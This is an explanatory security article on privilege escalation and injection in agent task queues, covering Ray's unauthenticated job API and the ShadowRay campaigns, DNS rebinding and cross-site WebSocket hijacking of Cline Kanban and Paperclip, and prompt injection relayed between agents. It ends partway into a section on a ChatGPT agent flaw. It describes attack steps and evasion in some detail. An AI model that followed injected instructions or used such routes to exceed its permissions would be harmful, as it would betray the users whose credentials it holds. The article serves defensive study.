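# Task queue injection and privilege escalation in multi-agent workflows

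## How agents pass tasks through queues

A task queue holds tasks until a program takes them out to be done. Computers have long handled print jobs and outgoing email this way, and developers now also put queues between AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, decides on steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A submitter (a person, a program or another agent) places a task in the queue. A dispatcher takes it out and starts a worker, the agent or process that does the task. The submitter is often an orchestrator, an agent that divides a large job into tasks and hands them to subagents.

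One agent submits a task to a queue, and another agent, the worker, carries it out later. By the time the worker starts, the submitter may have disconnected, leaving only a stored record of the request. If the record doesn't identify the submitter, or if anyone could have written it, the worker may still carry out the task with its own permissions. This is privilege escalation if the submitter never had those permissions.

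### Why agent systems use queues

OpenClaw runs agents in response to messages from WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and other channels. According to its documentation page *Command queue*, messages that arrive close together could start runs that compete for the same session records and logs and are more likely to hit the model provider's rate limits. OpenClaw therefore allows one turn at a time within a session and runs separate sessions in parallel. It sorts work into lanes, each with its own cap. By default, each session can run up to eight subagents at once, and a lane that nobody has configured allows one run at a time. Scheduled jobs have their own lanes so that a slow background job doesn't hold up a reply to a person.

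Even in this small queue, an urgent task can run before an ordinary task that arrived up to 15 seconds earlier, or a background task that arrived up to 30 seconds earlier. Once a task has waited longer than its limit, newer arrivals can no longer pass it.

Who can tamper with a queue depends largely on where it runs. OpenClaw's queue runs inside a single program, and outsiders can reach it only through the channels that program listens on. A network service is more exposed because anyone who can reach the server's address can try to send it a request, so the server has to check every request. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension of this type to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The server answers a request with a task handle instead of a result, and the client uses the handle to ask again later until the result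 is ready.

On a shared task board, workers claim tasks themselves. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's coding agent in which a lead session creates tasks and "teammates" pick up the next one that is unassigned and unblocked. The task list and the agents' mailboxes are files in the user's home directory. Claude Code checks each mailbox entry when it reads the file and discards malformed ones, but a correct format does not establish who wrote the entry. Any other program with write access to that directory could in principle submit tasks or messages.

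### One task from submission to result

Suppose Alice maintains a software project and asks an agent to read the week's bug reports and draft a fix for the worst bug.

The system has better evidence of Alice's identity when she submits a task than it does later. She has an open connection and a credential, such as a password or an access token, which the receiving program can verify then. Her name in the message body would not prove who she is, since anyone can type it.

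The queue then stores a record of the task. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to send each other work, a task has an ID, a context ID, a state, a history and artifacts (its outputs), according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards. The state moves through values such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines for its own task service. None of the task's five fields records Alice's permissions. To run the task under her permissions, a server must also keep an authorization context, a record of the sender and what she may do.

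OpenClaw stores the authenticated requester with each queued message and looks up the applicable policy when execution begins. If an administrator removes some of a requester's permissions while a task waits, the task runs without them. After a planned restart, messages that were still waiting run under their senders' current authority. After a crash, they stay in place without running, and the user has to send a new message. This is less convenient, but it prevents an old record from restoring permissions its sender has lost.

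Information about the sender is most easily lost at dispatch. The dispatcher has no connection to Alice, only the record and its own credentials. If the record doesn't name a sender, the dispatcher can refuse the task or run it under a default account, which usually has more privileges than a stranger should have. A task board may have no dispatcher. Anthropic uses file locking to stop two teammates from claiming the same task at once, and a teammate can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. The lock determines which worker gets the task but doesn't check whether that worker should have it.

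A worker executes a task using the task's text, a set of tools and a set of permissions, which can come from different sources. A Claude Code teammate starts with the lead's permission mode, with one exception, and if the lead runs with permission checks off, so do all its teammates. The permission mode does not depend on who wrote the task.

In OpenClaw, a second person can also intervene in a run that is already under way. If Alice has an active run and Bob writes in the same conversation, his message is added to her run by default and takes effect under her identity and permissions. According to the documentation, Bob can therefore influence actions that need permissions he lacks. If an administrator turns this feature off, Bob's message waits for a separate turn under his own identity.

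Last, the result has to get back to Alice. With MCP, her client uses the task handle to request the result. A careful server ties the task to an authorization context so that nobody else can fetch or cancel it. Many servers cannot do this, and a design note from the Model Context Protocol project concedes that the task ID is then the only defence. Anyone who has the ID can fetch or cancel the task. A function that lists all tasks would be unsafe on such a server because it would reveal their IDs. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 dropped the listing function. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the protocol no longer kept sessions, so it had no natural way to limit the list to a client's own tasks.

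### Four separate checks

Authentication checks who is making a request. Authorization checks whether that party may perform the requested action on that particular task or queue. Integrity means that nobody has changed a task undetected between submission and execution. Ordering integrity also requires that nobody has reordered, dropped, repeated or inserted tasks in the queue, and engineers use sequence numbers, leases and duplicate checks to protect it. Provenance is the record of where a task or instruction first came from, which may not be the party that submitted it.

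People often confuse authentication with authorization. *CWE-862*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives the example of a bulletin board that asks each user for a name and password, then displays whichever private message the user requests by number. Anyone who has logged in can therefore read everyone else's messages. MITRE's fix is to compare the message's "to" field with the name of the logged-in user. In a task queue, the same mistake would let Bob, with a valid login, read what Alice has asked her agents to do. MITRE also warns that role-based access control may not protect users from others who have the same role, and many workers in an agent system may share one.

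Suppose the developers have fixed all that, and Bob can see and submit only his own tasks. He asks an agent to summarize a web page. The server has authenticated him, he is allowed to make the request, and the task arrives unaltered. But a stranger has put a sentence on the page telling the agent to email Bob's files to an outside address. All three checks have passed, and only provenance would show that this instruction did not come from Bob.

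OpenClaw displays provenance labels such as "Alice · via CLI", where the second part records the program that submitted the message, here a command-line client. According to the documentation, a reported app name neither establishes who a person is nor grants any permission.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged caller induces to use its own authority on the caller's behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short paper based on a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

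Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

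Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds none of them adequate. The compiler can't reject files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one a given write should use.

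The engineers first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, the system gives it another for the statistics file, and the compiler specifies which one to use each time it writes. A user without access to the billing records has no capability for those records to pass to the compiler.

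A dispatcher or worker that runs every task under its own service account is in much the same position as the compiler. If Bob can't open the payroll file but the worker can, Bob can queue a request for a summary of it. The operating system checks the worker's permissions and allows the read.

### Prompt injection

Hardy's compiler at least kept file names separate from its own program code, but a language-model worker has no such firm boundary, because it takes its instructions from the text of the task and also receives the material it works on as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

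Anyone may file a bug report in Alice's project. If a report contains an instruction to the agent, the agent may follow it with the permissions of Alice's task, so an attacker doesn't need a login to the queue. If the agent then copies the instruction into a new task for a subagent, the subagent receives it from a trusted agent under valid credentials, with no record that an outsider wrote it.

To guard against this in Anthropic's agent teams, Claude Code tells the receiving agent that a message came from another Claude session and not from the user. A teammate can't approve a permission prompt on the user's behalf or get around a refusal by passing the denied action to another teammate. In "auto mode", the classifier that handles much of the approving also reviews each message between agents before delivery and treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted. For messages between sessions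 outside a team, Anthropic's *cross session messaging* can also hold a message until the user approves it or a change of mode or settings lets it through.

These measures differ in strength. A label on a message helps only to the extent that the model takes the label into account, and a classifier can misjudge a message. A permission prompt that only the user can answer still works when the model has been completely fooled.

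### Five points of attack

The table shows where an attacker can interfere with a queued task, using Alice's project as the example. In the third row, a lease is a worker's exclusive right to a task for a limited time. In the fourth row, replay means submitting a valid task or message a second time.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does | Example | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
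| Submitting | Places a task in a queue without the right to do so | A stranger who can reach the server queues a job in Alice's project | Authentication of the submitter; authorization for that queue |
| Reading | Fetches someone else's task or result | Bob obtains a task ID and reads Alice's draft fix for an unpublished security hole | Authorization for that particular task |
| Altering or claiming | Changes a waiting task, or takes it in place of the intended worker | Bob rewrites Alice's request, or his worker claims it and returns a false result | Authorization for that task; integrity checks; leases tied to a verified worker |
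| Reordering | Moves, drops, repeats or inserts tasks | The "publish" task runs before the "test" task, or a replay runs it twice | Ordering integrity |
| Running with the wrong permissions | Has a task run with authority its submitter lacks | Bob's task runs under Alice's account or the dispatcher's own | An authorization context that stays with the task, for instance in a signed token |

Prompt injection has no row because it can lead to any of the five. A worker that follows injected text can use its own valid credentials to submit, read or claim tasks.

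### CVE, CVSS and CWE

Published reports identify such flaws by CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and rate their severity with a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score. Each CVE number refers to one publicly disclosed flaw, so vendors, researchers and users can be sure they are discussing the same problem. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. CVSS scores range from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or above counts as critical. The score reflects factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login or an action by the victim, and how much damage it can do. Advisories usually print the base score, which does not account for how a particular organization has set up its machines.

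A CWE number (Common Weakness Enumeration) names the type of mistake behind a flaw. Three of MITRE's classes matter most for task queues.

MITRE's *CWE-306* defines missing authentication for a critical function as the absence of any authentication for functions that require a provable user identity or consume significant resources. An attacker in effect gains the privilege level of the exposed function, which can be very high for an agent with a command line. MITRE's examples include a workflow product that accepted all API requests without authentication by default, which attackers exploited in practice. According to MITRE, developers can introduce this weakness by requiring authentication on the main channel but not on a second one that they assume only their own software will use.

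CWE-862, missing authorization, occurs when a product performs no authorization check as someone tries to access a resource or perform an action. MITRE notes that it can arise when developers move a single-user application into a setting with many users, as happens when a personal agent joins a team's chat channel. MITRE also lists the weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products. Automated tools have trouble finding it in products with custom authorization schemes because the tools can't identify which functions were meant to be open to everyone.

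MITRE's *Incorrect Privilege Assignment* (CWE-266) defines this weakness as wrongly giving an actor a privilege, which creates an "unintended sphere of control" for that actor. A dispatcher that runs Bob's task with Alice's permissions has this weakness, even if it authenticated Bob correctly and he was allowed to submit the task.

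## Ray: job submission without a login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing jobs over many machines. Its developers deliberately left out a login, so for years anyone who could connect to a Ray cluster's job service could make it run a program. Intruders have been submitting their own jobs since at least February 2024.

Ray is general computing infrastructure that AI developers use to train, tune and serve models too large for one machine. The company Anyscale develops it, and the PyTorch Foundation now hosts the project, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*. A Ray job is an ordinary program, and no language model reads it or decides how to carry it out. But Ray has the same parts as an agent queue. A developer submits a job, a service on the cluster dispatches it, and one or more machines do the work.

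### From a request to a running program

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and usually some worker nodes. Ray's Jobs API shares a port with the web dashboard, 8265 by default. A developer sends the Jobs API a command, such as one that starts a Python script. Ray runs the command on the cluster, and the script can claim processors and start further tasks on other nodes. The dashboard displays each job's history and output.

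Ray's own guidance, *Security*, warns that anyone who can reach these ports can run arbitrary code on the cluster. Ray treats installing a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) the same as running a tuning experiment. An intruder therefore needs only an ordinary job, not a malformed request or a programming error, and the job runs with whatever permissions the cluster has.

This behaviour has the identifier CVE-2023-48022. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), an entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, gives the ratings behind its CVSS score of 9.8. An attacker can exploit it over the network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by the victim, and can seriously damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

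### The first campaign

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which became public on 28 November.

Four months later, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described a campaign that the firm named ShadowRay. Oligo dates the campaign's start to 5 September 2023, before the flaw was public, but the evidence for that date is weak. The first cryptocurrency miner Oligo noticed was from 21 February 2024. Public scanning data showed that an internet address linked to the miner had been accepting connections on the relevant port since September, but not what the address was used for then.

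The evidence of theft is better. In the job histories of compromised clusters, Oligo found commands that had read the machines' password hashes. It also found production database credentials, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. Oligo does not show that intruders used all of these, but each would have let them reach systems outside Ray. With a Hugging Face token, for example, an intruder could replace a company's published model with an altered one. Many of the clusters ran as root, the account with full control of a machine.

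Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters and estimated that the hardware that might have been affected was worth almost a billion dollars. Most of the clusters already contained miners or reverse shells, which give an intruder a remote command line.

### ShadowRay 2.0

The second campaign involved different attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that Oligo identified it in early November 2025 and that it could have been running since September 2024. The main group called itself IronErn440.

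To find victims, the attackers sent small jobs to addresses across the internet. Each job contained a command to contact an outside server that the attackers were watching, so they could tell which machines would run a stranger's job. Further jobs checked how many processors the machine had and looked for cloud credentials. The dashboard also let anyone read job results, so when a job failed, the attackers could read the error messages, correct the program and submit it again.

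Within a cluster, the attackers spread through Ray's scheduler. Ray lets a developer assign a task to a particular node, so the attackers listed every live node and assigned their program to each one. They didn't need a second flaw, because a job that the cluster accepts can also run tasks on its other machines.

Compromised clusters also sent test jobs to other Ray dashboards around the world. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this a self-propagating worm, but a worm in the strict sense copies itself from one victim to the next. In their outline, the attacker receives a signal from a new victim and then sends it the full program. They believe the attackers automated this, partly because the operation recovered so fast from takedowns. Even if they did, the spread seems to have depended on a server the attackers controlled.

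The attackers mainly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. They requested about 60% of a cluster's processors, gave their programs names that resembled system processes, and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard. They also shut down rival miners, since several criminal groups were competing for the same clusters. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

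Data was again at risk. The attackers obtained credentials that gave root access to a company's production database. A server on another cluster held a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Besides mining, the attackers ran a tool for taking websites offline.

Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the attack programs, because the code contained needless messages and explanatory comments of the kind such models often produce. The guess is reasonable, but the campaign didn't depend on who or what wrote the programs, since any submitted program would have run.

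Compromised machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a repository on GitLab, a code-sharing site. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November after Oligo reported it. The attackers had a replacement on GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub blocked their account on 17 November, they opened another within two hours. The takedowns interrupted the supply of malware, but the clusters remained open to new jobs.

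### What 230,000 exposed servers means

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000 in one passage and more than 200,000 in another. They refer to their own scans but credit the accompanying charts to Shodan, a search engine that probes internet addresses and records which services respond.

Here, "exposed" means that something resembling Ray answers at a public address. The service may not run a stranger's job, and nobody may have broken in. Lumelsky and Elbaz say they confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised, and that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. They don't give the size of either group. The attackers tested servers by submitting a job that reported back. This measured vulnerability more directly than a scan, but researchers can't lawfully run jobs on thousands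 of other people's machines.

Earlier counts show how much the total depends on the method. On 28 March 2024, two days after Oligo's first report, *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) from Censys, which also scans the internet, reported 315 affected hosts worldwide. Oligo was reporting thousands of compromised servers at the time. Part of the gap may come from counting different units, since a single public dashboard can control hundreds of machines that scanners can't detect. The two firms may also have used different signs to identify Ray.

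For the same reason, the apparent growth from a few thousand servers in 2024 to over 200,000 in 2025 is hard to interpret. Ray became more popular, but the count could also have risen because Shodan changed how it detects Ray or because many honeypots appeared after the first campaign.

Later accounts made the figure even less clear. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that many of the exposed servers belonged to startups, research laboratories and cloud-hosted AI systems, but SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* described many such servers as compromised. The number of clusters that intruders entered is unknown. Oligo's direct observations support a count of hundreds in the first campaign and "numerous" (SecurityWeek's word) in the second.

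### Is an open job service a vulnerability?

Anyscale and its critics agree on how Ray behaves and disagree about who should secure it.

Anyscale's position is that Ray is meant to run code, so running submitted code is not in itself a vulnerability. The documentation tells operators to keep clusters on a controlled network and to enforce security outside Ray, with firewalls or with a proxy that checks each caller. According to Oligo Security, Anyscale accepted that authorization was overdue but did not add it immediately because it was complex to build and could break existing installations.

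The case for running Ray without a login has considerable merit. A login would not make untrusted code safe, and a company that leaves a cluster open to the internet has ignored a clear warning. Plenty of internal software, including databases, has also relied on a closed network instead of a login.

The researchers answer that people don't install Ray as the documentation assumes. Oligo found public deployment templates that made the dashboard listen on every network interface and forwarded its port, which could expose it to the internet without the operator intending it. Oligo also criticized Ray's official guide to deploying on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across machines, for encouraging a similar setting. Industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't heard of the Jobs API.

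The dispute made the flaw harder to find. When a vendor contests a report, the CVE programme marks the entry "disputed" without deciding who is right, and many scanning tools then ignore it. Google's OSV database didn't list the flaw when Oligo looked in early 2024. It does now, but it gives 2.49.2 as the last affected version. Versions 2.50 and 2.51 had no authentication either, and a scanner that relied on OSV's range would not flag them.

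Oligo sells software that detects attacks on running programs, and it recommends that kind of product in both its reports. Its argument about defaults doesn't depend on this commercial interest, and Anyscale's conduct gives the argument some support. In a 2024 update, Anyscale pointed out that the Ray clusters it hosts for customers have authentication enabled, so it evidently thought a login was worth having where it was responsible for security itself. After Oligo's first report, Anyscale also released a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are reachable from outside.

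Network isolation remains necessary for Ray, but it is a poor substitute for authentication. One mistaken firewall rule can let everyone in. Because a firewall identifies only where a connection comes from, even a correct rule can't distinguish a developer's request from one that an intruder sends through the developer's machine.

### A request from inside the network

A second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, turned that last possibility into a practical attack. According to OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), a malicious web page or advertisement could use a developer's browser to submit a job. This put developers at risk even if they ran Ray only on a laptop with no port open to the internet.

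Ray's developers had foreseen attacks from browsers and tried to reject any job a browser submitted. Their check refused requests whose User-Agent header, which names the client's software, began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. But Firefox and Safari let a script on a web page change the header. Chrome didn't, because of a bug.

The attack also needed DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a private address as part of the attacker's website. Together, the two steps let a page submit jobs to Ray on the visitor's machine or on another machine in the same company network. The advisory calls the browser a confused deputy because the attacker uses the browser's access to reach machines behind the firewall.

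The flaw scored 9.4, and Ray 2.52.0 fixed it in November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

CISA has confirmed that the flaw was exploited, but not how widely. The agency published no account of the attacks and lists any use in ransomware as "unknown". The two ShadowRay campaigns exploited a different flaw and mostly involved clusters that anyone could reach directly.

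### Tokens and their limits

Version 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication. An operator generates a secret token, and every client and machine must send it with each request. Anyscale explained after the CISA listing that this would stop a browser attack even if the other defences failed, because a script from a malicious website cannot read or guess the token.

But the feature was off by default. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, issued a separate advisory for that default and scored it 9.3. Installing the new version without changing the settings closed the browser route, but anyone who could reach the port could still submit jobs without a login.

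Ray's maintainers have since introduced authentication by default in stages. According to Ray's guide to tokens, version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters, but one of the usual commands for starting a cluster only prints a warning if no token exists and then runs without one. Version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster. According to Ray's updated guide, from that version the same command won't start a cluster without a token, and a machine can't join a cluster if their settings don't match. Operators can still switch authentication off, but only explicitly.

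The maintainers have largely conceded the researchers' point about defaults, but they still tell operators to isolate clusters, and they describe the token as an additional layer of defence. They have reason to, because the token never expires, Ray stores it as plain text in the user's home directory, and anyone who can watch an unencrypted connection can copy it.

The token also doesn't identify who submitted a job, because everyone who uses the cluster has the same one. Ray has no permissions for individual developers within a cluster and doesn't isolate their jobs from each other. On Kubernetes, an administrator can grant access to Ray clusters user by user, but this doesn't isolate jobs within a cluster. Ray's maintainers recommend using separate clusters to isolate jobs.

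A team that protected an agent queue with one shared token would have the same problem, because the dispatcher couldn't use the token to decide whether a task should run with Alice's permissions or Bob's.

Agents also make a shared token harder to keep secret. On a developer's machine, any program running under the developer's account can read Ray's token file. If one of those programs is an agent that can run shell commands, a prompt injection could make it read the token and submit a job, which the cluster would accept because the token is valid.

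## Cline Kanban, Paperclip and ChatGPT Workspace Agents: forged browser requests

Many agent tools run a small server on the developer's computer and don't require a login. The server listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 (localhost), which a computer uses to connect to itself, so other machines can't connect directly. But the developer's browser can, and it runs scripts from websites the developer visits. In 2026 researchers showed that a web page could use this route to send instructions to agents in two such tools, Cline Kanban and Paperclip. A third flaw, in ChatGPT, let a single link create an agent that worked for an attacker.

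### How a web page reaches a local service

Under the same-origin policy, which Netscape introduced in 1995, browsers let a script read data only from its own origin, meaning the same protocol, host name and port. A script from a malicious site therefore can't read a response from 127.0.0.1 unless the local server allows it.

The policy still lets a browser send some requests to other origins, such as form submissions, and only stops the script from reading the response. By then the server may have acted on the request. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a web page exploits this to make a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. If the visitor is logged in to the target site, the browser may attach the login cookie, which makes the request look genuine. A local service without a login will accept the request even without a cookie.

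WebSockets, the lasting two-way connections that web pages use for live updates, are more exposed. The browser opens one with an ordinary web request, whose Origin header names the site the script came from. If the server accepts the connection, the script can send and read messages, as Layani (2026) explains in *Hijacking the Agent*. The WebSocket standard recommends that servers check the header but doesn't require it.

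DNS rebinding lets an attacker bypass the same-origin policy. The domain name system (DNS) translates host names into network addresses, and a domain's owner controls which addresses are returned for it. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* describes the steps. When a visitor opens the attacker's site, the attacker's DNS server first returns the site's real address, and the browser loads a script from there. When the browser looks up the name again, the DNS server returns 127.0.0.1. Browsers identify an origin by its name, not its address, so the script can now send requests to the local service and read the responses. The attacker must serve the page on the local service's port, because the port is part of the origin.

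| Route | What the attacker's page can do | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request | Send some requests, usually without reading the responses | Origin header, or a secret token that only the service's own page holds |
| WebSocket | Send and read | Origin header, or a secret token |
| DNS rebinding | Send and read, but without the user's login cookies | Host header, or a login |

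The Host header names the site the browser is trying to reach. After rebinding, it still contains the attacker's domain, so a server can reject the request by accepting only names on a fixed list. Comparing the Origin and Host headers would not work, because both would contain the attacker's domain. HTTPS also prevents the attack, since the local service has no certificate for that domain.

Browsers store DNS answers for a while, and some restrict requests from public websites to local addresses. GitHub considers these defences incomplete and describes a way around the restriction on Linux and macOS. A firewall at the edge of the network, which Ray cluster operators were told to rely on, doesn't block these requests because the browser sending them is already inside the network.

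### Cline Kanban: three open endpoints

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its Kanban feature shows the agent's work as a board of tasks on a web page, where the developer creates, assigns and tracks them. A server on the developer's machine connects the page to the agent.

Layani works for Oasis Security, which sells software for managing agents' access. He found that the Kanban server checked neither the Origin header nor any credential on its three WebSocket endpoints (addresses that each offer one function).

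The first endpoint streamed the state of the board. As soon as a page connected, the server sent it the location of the developer's projects, task titles and descriptions, code branch names, and the developer's conversations with the agent, which could include passwords. It then sent updates as the developer worked.

The second endpoint was connected to the agent's terminal. While the agent had a task running, a page could send an instruction followed by the equivalent of pressing Enter, and the agent would process it as if the developer had typed it. The page needed a task ID and a workspace ID, but the first endpoint supplied both. The third endpoint let a page stop any running task. Any website could therefore read the developer's tasks, add instructions to them and cancel them. Layani's attack worked in Chrome, Firefox and Arc.

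By default, Kanban's agent used a "bypass permissions" setting, which let it run shell commands and change files without asking the developer. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent run commands with the developer's full permissions, including access to cloud credentials and the keys for other machines.

Layani recommends switching the setting off. This would restore a human check, but perhaps a weak one, because a page that could type into the agent's terminal might also have been able to answer a permission prompt there. Layani doesn't report testing this.

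OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026) recommends two main repairs. The server should reject WebSocket connections whose Origin header names any site but Kanban's own page. It should also generate a random secret at startup, give it to that page and require it on every connection. The Origin check is enough to stop other websites, because browsers don't let scripts forge the header. Other programs on the machine can forge it, but the secret stops those that don't know it.

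Layani's *Cross the Cline* (2026) reports that version 0.1.66 of the Kanban package fixed the flaw with origin validation and token-based authentication, but does not detail the new code. MITRE's official record, *Cline Kanban Server has a Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026), stated in June that no patch was publicly available, so a developer who relied on it could have missed the update. The record tracks the main Cline package, not the Kanban package that contained the flaw, and may repeat an advisory from before the fix. It rates the severity at 9.6, while Oasis rated it 9.7.

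There are no known attacks on Kanban users. In early June, CISA's assessment in the MITRE record listed only a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works. But victims would have had trouble noticing an attack, because the server didn't log the Origin header and an injected instruction looked like the developer's own typing in the terminal history.

### Paperclip: a weaker check on imports

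Paperclip is an open-source program for running what its developers call "zero-human companies". Each company has its own agents and tasks, and one server can host several companies that are meant to stay separate. An adapter determines how an agent runs. By design, the "process" adapter runs whatever command is in the agent's configuration, so anyone who can add such an agent and wake it can run commands with the server's permissions.

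Layani's *Breaking the Paperclip* reported three flaws in August 2026. The most severe, CVE-2026-41679, scored 10.0. It affected servers that users sign in to over a network, and an attacker could exploit it without a victim's browser or an existing account.

By default, anyone could register an account, and Paperclip didn't verify the email address. The new user could then request a permanent key for a command-line client. Paperclip required someone to approve the request, but let the same user do it. The resulting key gave "board" access, a level below instance administrator.

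Only an instance administrator could create a company directly, but any user with board access could create one by importing a bundle of files. The bundle could define an agent with the process adapter and a command of the attacker's choice. Paperclip made the attacker a member of the imported company. When the attacker asked to wake the agent, the server confirmed their membership and ran the command. The attack took six requests.

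The direct route for creating companies had the right check, so the developers had evidently considered who should be allowed to create them. They seem to have treated an import as only a data transfer, although it could also install a program and give the attacker permission to start it.

The self-approved key is harder to judge. GCVE's *GHSA-68QG-G8MG-6PR7* (2026), a copy of the original advisory in a public vulnerability database, calls unauthorized board access "the real problem" and recommends that nobody be allowed to approve their own request. Yet many command-line tools have users approve their own logins by confirming in a browser that they started them. This is safe if the key grants no more access than the user's account should have. In Paperclip, any stranger could open an account, and that account already had too much access. Anyone with a board key could also approve or reject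 requests in other companies and cancel their agents' runs, because those routes didn't check membership.

Paperclip fixed the flaw in version 2026.416.0 by adding the missing authorization check. Only an instance administrator can now create a company through an import, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. The same check applies to import previews. The developers also tightened the company checks on approvals and related operations. They kept open registration available because new users need it to get started. Layani doesn't list a ban on self-approval among the changes. A stranger may still be able to get a board key on a server with open registration, so the operator depends on every other route having the right check.

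The second flaw, which scored 8.3, shows why that is risky. Paperclip let requests without a login through the server with "no actor" as their identity and relied on each route to reject them, but several routes didn't. One returned the issues that an agent had worked on during a run to anyone who knew the run's ID, and others disclosed the server's version and the instructions written for its agents. The developers added a membership check to the first, required a login for most of the agent instructions and limited what strangers could learn about the server. Layani recommends that a server instead refuse every request unless the developers have marked the route as public.

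### Did attackers exploit Paperclip?

Attackers have probably exploited CVE-2026-41679, a flaw in Paperclip, but little is known about how. GCVE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) contains two assessments of the flaw. In April, CISA listed only a proof of concept. On 17 August, the catalogue run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and a network of European incident-response teams marked it as exploited. The catalogue entry cites a report of "successful exploitation" from a response team, with 75% confidence. It lists the type of exploitation as unknown and doesn't identify any victims or attackers.

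By then, attackers could copy working requests from the advisory, published on 10 April. By 6 August, they could also use a module for Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attack programs, according to *Technical details disclosed for a max-severity Paperclip vulnerability* (2026) by the security company Field Effect. Field Effect dates the repaired version to 16 April, so operators could protect their servers from this attack by updating well before the ENISA entry.

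Errors in the CVE record's version data may have left some operators unaware that their version was vulnerable. The description gives 2026.416.0 as the first fixed version, but the list of affected versions stops at 2026.410.0. A scanner that used the list would have missed any vulnerable release between the two.

### Paperclip's local mode

The third flaw affected developers who ran Paperclip on their own machines. In local mode, the server listened on the loopback address and treated every request as coming from an instance administrator. It also accepted any name in the Host header, so a web page could reach it through DNS rebinding.

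In Layani's demonstration, the attacker's domain resolved to both the attacker's server and 127.0.0.1. The browser loaded a page from the server. When the server stopped responding, the browser tried 127.0.0.1, which let the page send requests to Paperclip as an administrator. The page imported a company with a process agent and woke the agent, which ran a command with the developer's permissions. The stricter import check would not have prevented this, because in local mode the page already had administrator rights.

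The flaw scored 9.6. *CVE-2026-77087* (2026), its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives 9.4 under a newer version of the scoring system. Layani and NVD list 0.3.1 as the fixed version, while Field Effect says 2026.416.0 contains all three fixes. Paperclip now checks the Host header and rejects a rebound request before it reaches the API. It also restricts which adapters some imports may use, and can hold newly imported agents for approval.

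The Host check blocks the browser route that Layani used, but it doesn't authenticate callers. Another program on the machine can put an accepted hostname in the header, and if local mode still makes every caller an administrator, that program has full control of Paperclip.

The ENISA entry doesn't cover this flaw, and no known attacks have used it. But attackers have exploited the similar browser flaw in Ray.

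Other developers have left out the same checks. In May 2026, the GCVE database reported that dynoxide's local MCP server was open to both DNS rebinding and cross-site requests. In July, it listed a flaw in the official Ruby toolkit for MCP, whose web transport ignored both the Host and Origin headers. Every server built on that transport was vulnerable unless its developer added a check.

A password doesn't help much if the server relaxes its checks for loopback connections. TechIntelPro reported on an earlier flaw, found by Oasis, in which OpenClaw required a password but did not limit the rate of guesses from the machine it ran on. A script on a web page could guess passwords at high speed and, once it had the right one, register itself as a trusted device without the user seeing a prompt.

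### AgentForger: a link that created an agent

AgentForger affected OpenAI's own website and did not involve loopback. ChatGPT Workspace Agents can work in services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and run on a schedule. A user normally creates an agent by chatting with a builder, which sets up the agent's instructions, connections and approval rules. The user can then test the agent and publish it.

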